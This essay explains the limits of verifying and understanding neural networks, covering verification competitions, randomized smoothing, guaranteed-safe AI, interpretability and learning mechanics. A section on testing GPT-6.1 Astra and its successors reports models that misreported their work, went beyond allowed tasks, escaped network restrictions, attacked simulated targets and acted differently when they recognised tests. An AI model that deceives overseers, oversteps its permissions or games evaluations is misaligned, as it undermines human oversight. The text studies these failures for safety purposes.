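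Each proof covers one set of weights. Retraining with another seed can produce a network that scores the same but behaves differently, so the engineer has to verify the new network. The proof also depends on the verifier, which may contain mistakes. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, and it included some networks with known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools. Claude Code, a coding agent, did most of the work on the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months.

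Even correct verifiers usually analyse networks in exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. A network close to the limit of its specification can therefore satisfy it in exact arithmetic but violate it when run on a computer. The organizers gave credit for counterexamples whose outputs missed the required values by up to 0.0001, but did not accept them as evidence against another tool's proof.

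### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers have to follow every unit in a network, but randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works on networks too large for case-splitting. It replaces a classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify an image, $g$ makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value, runs $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer.

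Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far someone can change the image without changing $g$'s answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer stays the same within the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

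where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with area $p$ to its left. For noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.25\times 2.56 = 0.64$.

The worst case for a two-class problem is a straight boundary between the classes. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, which is a distance of 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Moving the image 0.64 straight towards the boundary puts half of the copies on each side, and moving it any further changes the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no other shape of boundary lets a smaller move change the answer.

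The engineer has to estimate the two probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Suppose $f$ gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the rule for failure-free tests, $p_A$ is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 1.4. With 100,000 copies, all given the same answer, the radius would rise only to about 2.0.

These radii are small. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An ImageNet photograph usually enters a network as 150,528 numbers. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over all of them changes each by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. The same distance could also change a single number by 64% of its range. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's ImageNet classifier gave the correct answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images.

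Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or taking it with another camera usually changes it by far more than the guarantee covers. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct, so a smoothed classifier that mislabels a goat as a sheep may be guaranteed to repeat the error on slightly altered images. Because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$ and not to the network $f$, each prediction requires running the network many times. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses other kinds of noise to guarantee regions of other shapes.

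### Why the methods do not carry over to chat models and agents

The vision transformers in the first table above have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their developers made them shallow and narrow because the attention mechanism is hard to verify. A chat model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger than these, and over 700 times larger than even the VGG-16 classifier.

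Even with faster verifiers, it would be difficult to cover all the inputs to a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An image classifier also has a vast number of possible inputs, but a verifier can treat all the images within a small distance of a given image as one region, and a person would give them all the same label. Text has no such distance, because adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses what the model should do.

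The sentence classifier in the competition shows how far current verification methods are from handling a chat model. It is meant to recognize certain requests, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and used verifiers to try to prove that a network with 128 hidden units gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof doesn't cover paraphrases whose numbers fall outside the box, the language model that produced the numbers, or the chatbot's reply.

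A verifier also needs a specification that a program can check, and nobody has one for honesty. It would have to define when a reply asserts something, whether the assertion is true, and whether the model had reason to think otherwise. Developers instead ask people or other models to grade samples of replies. If an engineer used such a grader as the specification, a proof would guarantee only that the grader approves every reply, including any false ones it fails to recognize.

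Some narrower rules are precise enough to check automatically. A bank can forbid its chat assistant to output customers' account numbers, and enforce this with a filter that checks every reply against a list of those numbers. The filter is ordinary software, so an engineer can verify it without knowing anything about the network. But a filter that looks for digits would miss an account number spelled out in words.

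Agents that use software tools pose a further problem, because whether an action is acceptable depends on its effects. An engineer can block payments above a limit or cut off internet access, but these blocks work only if the agent can't get around them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 an agent that OpenAI was training offline exploited a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

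### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should work towards safety guarantees for powerful AI systems. Critical infrastructure has to meet strict safety standards, and they expect that some AI systems will soon be at least as dangerous if they fail. Above a certain level of risk or capability, they think developers should have to show that a system is safe.

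One approach to guaranteeing behaviour has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm rather than show that harm is impossible.

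The drone controller in the 2026 competition is a small-scale example. Its world model is a small network trained to imitate the drone's movement. The specification requires an energy-like quantity to fall as the drone moves, so that the drone settles into a steady position. Verifiers try to prove that this quantity falls from every state in a given region.

The most serious objection to the proposal is that the proof is only as good as the world model. In the same example, the proof covers a model of the drone's movement, and the real drone may behave differently in a gust of wind. This gap matters far more for a chat model or an agent, whose effects depend on how people respond. To predict whether advice will harm someone, a world model would have to include that person. Specifying harm would also raise the same difficulty as specifying honesty.

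Supporters can reply that a proof can cover the AI system's output instead of the system itself. If a system designs a railway timetable, a checker can verify that the timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once, whatever network produced it. Checking a finished proof is usually much easier than finding one, so an untrusted system could also write the proof. This is a good answer for tasks with a precise goal, such as timetables, control systems and much software. It is less helpful for open-ended conversation, which has no agreed formula for a good result.

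Progress since 2024 has been mostly on such precise tasks. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up. In 2026, the competition introduced a new version of its specification language that can describe properties involving several networks and non-linear operations. The old version could not express the physics of a power grid, so researchers had to build it into the network they wanted to verify. Vibecheck's second place suggests that AI systems can help build verifiers, although someone still has to check that the verifiers are correct. No developer has published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose chat model.

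### Testing GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers of chat models and agents therefore rely on tests, and the results can be enough to stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform.

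Training had not ruled this behaviour out, and may have encouraged it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline, so it evidently could not yet explain it.

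Rejecting a model takes much less evidence than guaranteeing its behaviour. A single failure refutes the claim that a model never exceeds its limits. Showing that a new model fails more often than an old one takes more runs. By the rule for comparing two methods, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,400 runs of each model.

A test that finds no failures does not prove that a model never fails. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it announced a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for an earlier model and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Even if the test cases were random, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3% after 100 runs without a failure.

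The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in different simulated situations, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorized attack on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs. The two results are compatible because the tests used different situations. The institute also noted that the model may have behaved differently because it realized it was in a simulation.

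OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But OpenAI found that it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and that it showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested.

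If a model can tell tests from real use, the bound from failure-free tests no longer applies to real use, however many tests it passes. The tests can overstate or understate how well the model behaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

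OpenAI accepts that it cannot test a model in every possible situation. It monitors models in use and gives other AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. These agents change the task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt, so they can find failures too rare to appear in a random sample. Finding a failure proves that it can happen, but finding none sets no upper limit on the failure rate, because the agents did not choose their cases at random from ordinary use.

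## How far researchers can understand a network found by search

OpenAI's engineers knew how they had trained GPT-6.1 Astra but could not yet explain why it had become more deceptive. Whether they understood the model depends on whether understanding it includes being able to explain its behaviour.

### Four kinds of understanding

A researcher who knows the recipe for a network knows its architecture, data, update rule, hyperparameters and seed, and could train the same network again. A researcher who can predict the loss can estimate before a run how well the network will do on held-out data. It is harder to predict what the network will do in a kind of situation where nobody has tried it. Explaining by mechanism means identifying the computations inside the network that produce its outputs.

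A person can know a procedure completely and still be unable to predict its result. For example, one rule takes a positive whole number and halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this rule from 27 produces numbers as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps, but nobody has proved that every starting number reaches 1. Training a network also repeats a short rule, but it updates millions of numbers at once and depends on a large dataset.

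Researchers can predict a network's score well without knowing how it reaches its answers. McCoy and colleagues knew exactly how they had fine-tuned their 100 copies of BERT, and after a few runs they could have predicted the next copy's score on the standard test. But they couldn't have predicted from the fine-tuning procedure or the score how heavily that copy would rely on the word-matching shortcut.

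People can also predict a system's behaviour without being able to explain it. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from an 18-year cycle in their records, without knowing how the Earth and Moon move. Conversely, a researcher might find the part of a language model that identifies what a pronoun refers to and still be unable to predict how the model will answer a medical question.

Researchers therefore understand how a neural network is built and trained, and they partly understand its loss, so the common claim that nobody understands neural networks is too broad. The serious dispute is about how well they understand how the network works internally and how it will behave in new cases.

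### The argument for pessimism

The argument that search leaves engineers with systems they can't reliably understand goes as follows:

1. Engineers keep a configuration because it scored well, whatever the reason for the score.
2. If no score measured a property, nobody selected for it.
3. Tests cover only a small part of the situations in which people will use the network.
4. Researchers can therefore only infer its behaviour in new situations from past cases, and they may turn out to be wrong.

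Nguyen thinks testing has replaced understanding in deep learning. D'Amour and colleagues supplied much of the evidence that networks with equal scores can differ in ways that no score measured. OpenAI accepts that it cannot test a model in every possible situation.

Developers adopted SwiGLU without an explanation, which supports the claim that engineers select by score. But the search contributes little to what makes a network hard to understand. Choosing one of 1,000 configurations settles at most 10 bits of information, while the digit reader's weights take up 2.5 million bits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Even if a theorist had derived the best architecture from first principles, training would still have set the weights,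 and nobody would know more about what they compute.

Gradient descent also selects by score, because it moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the training loss. A defender of the argument can point this out, but the argument then applies to all trained networks, including those whose architecture didn't come from a search.

### Properties that no score measured

A network can have a good property that nobody selected for, because the property may come with a high score. Simon and colleagues describe an example in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. When researchers gave the same noise to models with two quite different architectures, the images were nearly identical, even though the researchers had not trained the models to produce matching images.

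How much an unmeasured property benefits from selection depends on its correlation $r$ with the score. If an engineer picks the best-scoring of $n$ networks and both quantities follow bell curves, the winner's average advantage on the other property, in standard deviations, is

$$r\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the best score's average lead in standard deviations, about 2.5 for 100 networks. With the correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found for BERT, about 0.4 for spelling errors and 0.07 for the word-matching shortcut, picking the best of 100 networks gains one standard deviation on spelling errors and less than a fifth of one on the shortcut.

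So equating "not selected for" with "absent" overstates the argument. But an engineer can learn how a property correlates with the score only by measuring it. For a property that nobody has thought of, the correlation could even be negative. Users' ratings probably pushed GPT-4o towards flattery in this way before OpenAI had a test for it.

### Situations that no test covered

If 10,000 random tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is the same whether the network could receive a million different prompts or $10^{5000}$. A statistician can therefore argue that testing only a small part of all possible inputs doesn't matter, as long as the tests and the uses come from the same distribution. Pessimists worry about what happens after the distribution changes.

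Some sciences make predictions that still hold after such changes. Nguyen points out that the gravity measured on the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in its orbit. In deep learning, networks tend to improve with more computation and to forget old data when engineers retrain them on new data, but he thinks such predictions typically hold only in closely related settings.

Engineers in other fields can often infer from a hard test that easier, untested cases are safe. A beam that holds 20 tonnes in a test will hold 5 tonnes in the same place, because the stress increases with the load. People likewise expect someone who can do research-level mathematics to compare two decimals correctly. Nguyen notes that this expectation fails for language models. Models that can solve research-level problems have also answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Without a reliable ordering from easy to hard,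 passing a difficult test gives less assurance about simpler cases than it would for a person or a beam.

### Medicine, aircraft and long records

All knowledge of untested cases is provisional to some degree, and people rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Simon and colleagues recall that people developed aeroplanes partly by trial and error, which helped inspire the theory of aerodynamics, and that this theory then led to better aeroplanes. LeCun used similar examples in the 2017 dispute over whether deep learning was alchemy.

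The usual reply is that these fields have stable conditions or long records of use. Human bodies in 1970 worked much as they did in 1900, so seventy years of experience with aspirin applied to the next patient. When conditions change, the same reasoning can fail badly. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in the 1950s, seemed safe in adults but caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it.

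In some ways, neural networks are easier to test than medicines. A released model's weights stay fixed until someone changes them, and testers can run exact copies of the model millions of times, which doctors can't do with a patient. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users also collects more recorded uses in a week than many drugs do in years. But a week of use reveals little about how the model will act with next year's tools, or after users have discovered what makes it fail. By then, the developer may have replaced it with a new model that has no record of use.

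The argument therefore justifies more caution about new situations than is needed for aspirin. It doesn't show that nobody can understand these networks, because it is based on the assumption that scores and past behaviour are the only evidence. Researchers might also learn how a network will behave by examining its mechanism, or from a theory of how training works.

### How researchers look for a mechanism

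Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Researchers usually look for features, which are internal patterns that stand for something in the input, and circuits, which are parts of the network that combine features to do a task. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a feature is usually a direction in the space of many units' outputs rather than one unit.

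Researchers often use patching to test whether a feature matters. They run the network on two inputs, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If it does, they conclude that those values carry the relevant information.

Patching can mislead researchers. Suppose a network has two internal values, $p$ and $q$. For one type of sentence $p$ is 1 and for the other it is −1, but it has no effect on the output. The output depends on $q$, which is always 0 in normal use. A researcher patches the direction halfway between $p$ and $q$, copying it from a run where $(p, q) = (1, 0)$ into a run where $(p, q) = (−1, 0)$. This adds 1 to both values and gives (0, 1). The change in $q$ changes the output, and the researcher wrongly concludes that this direction normally carries information about the sentence type to the output.

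Makelov and colleagues identified this kind of illusion after other researchers had used patching to find a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2. In response to such cases, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes that everyone in the field who makes a causal claim should list their assumptions, test at least one of them, and state how the conclusions would change if the main ones failed.

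### A proof based on an explanation

The best evidence that an explanation can support a guarantee comes from very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with a different seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all, and the networks were right on an average of 99.92% of them.

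The team examined one network and found a simple mechanism. The attention layer gives each number a weight that depends on its size and hardly at all on its position. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 5, 12, 40 and 41, then 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The layer copies the numbers to the output in these proportions, so the network's answer is 41. Measurements on the other 150 networks confirmed that they work the same way, so the seed made little difference on this task.

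Gross and colleagues then used this knowledge to prove accuracy without checking every input. They showed that for a network of this type, being right on certain simpler inputs guarantees being right on a more complicated one. To cover the input 7, 20, 50, 30, for example, it is enough to check inputs that end in 30, have 50 as their largest number, and otherwise use only 7s or only 20s. Other proofs replaced parts of the network with simplified versions and allowed for the error. These are the average results:

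| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Treat parts of the mechanism separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also reduce attention to its main pattern | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |

Checking only the simpler inputs takes about four million times less computation than checking them all, and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five points. Simplifying further reduces the computation by at most another factor of 16 and lowers the proved accuracy by 25 points, although the networks themselves are just as accurate. The proved accuracy falls because the explanation leaves out details, and a proof has to assume that those details do as much harm as possible. In one variant that handled them crudely, it dropped to almost zero.

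This problem probably gets worse in larger networks. Suppose 100 units each contribute an unexplained error of 0.01 to a sum. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof without more information has to allow for 1. With 10,000 units, the typical total is about 1 and the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about the typical case, which would not be strict guarantees.

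Even so, the bound can be used to judge how accurately an explanation describes a network. Among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for networks that the explanation described more accurately.

### Many explanations for one network

Without such a proof, researchers usually judge an explanation by how well it reproduces what the network does, and many explanations can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways, for instance as

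$$(a\text{ or }b)\text{ and not }(a\text{ and }b)$$

or as

$$(a\text{ and not }b)\text{ or }(b\text{ and not }a)$$

Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual strategies for explaining a network. In one, a researcher first finds a circuit that does the task by itself and then works out what its units compute. They tried removing every combination of units and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent readings of its units as logical operations, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

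In the other strategy, a researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for groups of units that match its steps. A group matches a step only if changing its units has the same effect as changing that step. Even under this stricter test, both algorithms the researchers tried fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to its units.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations increased from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Training the same network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

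Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have rival explanations. One answer is that an explanation only has to be useful for predicting the network's behaviour or changing it as intended. Some researchers defended patching on these grounds after the illusion was discovered. Physics also has rival descriptions, such as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which are built on different quantities but give the same predictions.

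That comparison holds only if the rival explanations also make the same predictions about new cases. The two versions of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, but two circuits that match on all the tested inputs may differ on an untested one. A researcher who keeps whichever circuit best reproduces familiar behaviour is selecting by score, so the explanation can be underspecified in the same way as the network. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in these experiments, because simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one.

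These were toy networks, and real language models may be more constrained. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why. In the small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, a clear mechanism recurred across many seeds, although nobody counted the rival explanations.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find features in large language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's internal values $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

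$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Here TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each entry in the dictionary is a candidate feature, which a researcher can label by looking at the texts that activate it. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model this way and then check statements such as "a model will never lie".

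In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random seed. They trained two autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoders' starting weights. An algorithm then paired the two autoencoders' features to make the pairs as similar as possible. The researchers counted a feature as shared if the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

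For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, they shared only 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of one dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many unshared features had no clear meaning, but some did. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well which texts would activate it. Its partner in the other dictionary was about something else. So a model may have a feature related to deception even if a researcher finds none in a single dictionary.

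The amount of overlap depends on the method. It was higher with an older type of autoencoder, and earlier work with smaller dictionaries found more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two dictionaries might also divide the same information differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's internal values, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

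### Interpretability in 2026

Researchers now disagree about what the field should aim for. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp that wants a full scientific account of networks and a pragmatic camp that wants to change or monitor particular behaviours. Researchers also haven't agreed on what counts as a mechanistic description. Many assume that features are directions, that a behaviour depends on a few identifiable parts, that only a few features are active at once, and that complicated computations are combinations of simple ones. Nobody has worked out in general when these assumptions hold.

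Another problem is that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an explanation is complete, minimal or general, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians. It suggests measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for, as statisticians do with regressions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst must make, each in ways an expert could defend, and concludes that evidence about circuits does not hold when those choices change. That is worrying if a company submits a circuit to a regulator as evidence, because an equally competent analyst might have submitted a different one.

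Researchers have also had successes. For example, they could tell from a small model's attention patterns which grammatical rule it would apply to unfamiliar sentences, which they could not tell from its scores.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues examine whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They believe it could help with monitoring and control, particularly for models that behave well only while being tested. However, they write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that tests miss. They also warn that partial or wrong explanations can create false confidence, and want researchers to combine internal evidence with tests of behaviour. On present evidence, that is the sensible way to use interpretability. Examining a model's internals can expose a specific fault that a researcher already suspects, but it can't yet establish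 that a large model has no others.

### The case for learning mechanics

A theory of training might allow researchers to predict what a network will learn, instead of having to examine each one afterwards. Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that such a theory is taking shape. They call it learning mechanics, because it describes how weights move under the influence of gradients, as mechanics in physics describes how objects move under forces. They give five lines of evidence:

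| Line of evidence | Example from deep learning | Comparison from physics |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without non-linear functions | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the equations | Networks of infinite width | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws, training at the edge of stability | Kepler's laws |
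| Hyperparameters that theorists can separate out | Learning rates that carry over from narrow to wide networks | Rescaling a problem to remove its units |
| Similar results in different settings | Similar representations in separately trained networks | Different materials behaving alike near a phase change |

The five lines of evidence differ in strength. Theorists have solved simplified networks exactly, but those networks lack most of what makes real ones useful. The measured laws hold for large models, but most are unexplained. The theory for carrying learning rates from narrow to wide networks is the clearest example of one that engineers can use. The evidence that different networks learn similar representations depends on how similarity is measured, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge.

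Some researchers want a theory of deep learning that starts from the equations of training, makes numerical predictions anyone can check, and has clearly stated limits. They expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. They also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case.

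A physicist can accurately predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where any one molecule will go. A similar theory of neural networks could predict a network's loss but miss a rare failure. Suppose a language model's loss is 5 higher than usual on one prompt in 100,000. This raises the average loss by 0.00005, which nobody would notice in a total of about 2, even though that prompt might lead an assistant to give out a customer's details.

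Simon and colleagues acknowledge this distance from behaviour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They write that learning mechanics is "the farthest from model psychology". One reason is that meaningful categories are hard to put into equations. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, and Simon and colleagues say people invented deep learning because of this difficulty.

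Simon and colleagues expect the theory to help indirectly, by giving interpretability a firmer foundation. A theorist might derive the conditions under which features are directions, or explain when and why a circuit forms during training. Researchers could then rely on such assumptions only where they hold. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on results that don't exist yet. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature among ten open problems that they expect the theory to solve within a decade.

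### Criticism of learning mechanics

In *Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about the paper, the reviewer grants that there will probably be some theory but doubts it will be broad or useful. According to the reviewer, theorists in this area have mostly explained results that were already known. The main exception is the transfer of learning rates, which engineers could have worked out by experiment or from a much simpler model. Engineers the reviewer had talked to did not find the theory useful for large language models.

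The reviewer's more important criticism is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, let alone a rigorous way to audit one. Even if the programme succeeded completely, in the reviewer's view, it would fall short of the scientific theory of deep learning that the paper's title promises. Simon and colleagues can reply that they never claimed to explain everything, and that their paper said other approaches would have to cover the higher levels. This reply answers the charge of overclaiming better than the concern about audits.

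One commenter on the review suggested that the explanation for the largest models may lie mainly in the data, since capable theorists have studied the training process for years without explaining these models. The reviewer objected that the learner must matter too, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and saw no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful than a theory of training. Simon and colleagues think researchers need both.

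Another commenter defended the theorists by comparing them to physicists in the early twentieth century, who could not explain everything about the Sun. It would have been a mistake to conclude that those physicists had the wrong tools, the commenter argued, because a theory may explain very little until enough of its parts are in place. The reviewer replied that physicists before the Second World War already knew what the Sun was made of and where its energy came from. Deep learning theorists have measured regularities such as scaling laws, but have only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable networks.

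Within days, however, after talking to one of the theory's defenders and rereading older papers, the reviewer partly changed position and wrote that the first verdict had been too harsh. The method for carrying learning rates to wider networks grew out of earlier work at Google on how signals pass through the layers of a very wide network at the start of training, though the reviewer had first seen it as the isolated achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang. Other theorists had found a way to describe wide networks whose hidden layers keep learning, whereas a better-known theory effectively kept those layers fixed. The reviewer now credited this tradition with steady progress and with predictions that experiments had confirmed.

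Despite the concession, the reviewer considered it far from established that theorists will explain why training produces networks that do well on new data, why some architectures work better than others, or which features a network will learn.

Knowing in advance which features a network will learn would help most in predicting its behaviour. Anyone can calculate from the starting weights whether the two-weight model will rely more on shape or on ink, but no existing theory could have predicted which of the small transformers that turned statements into questions would learn the correct rule.
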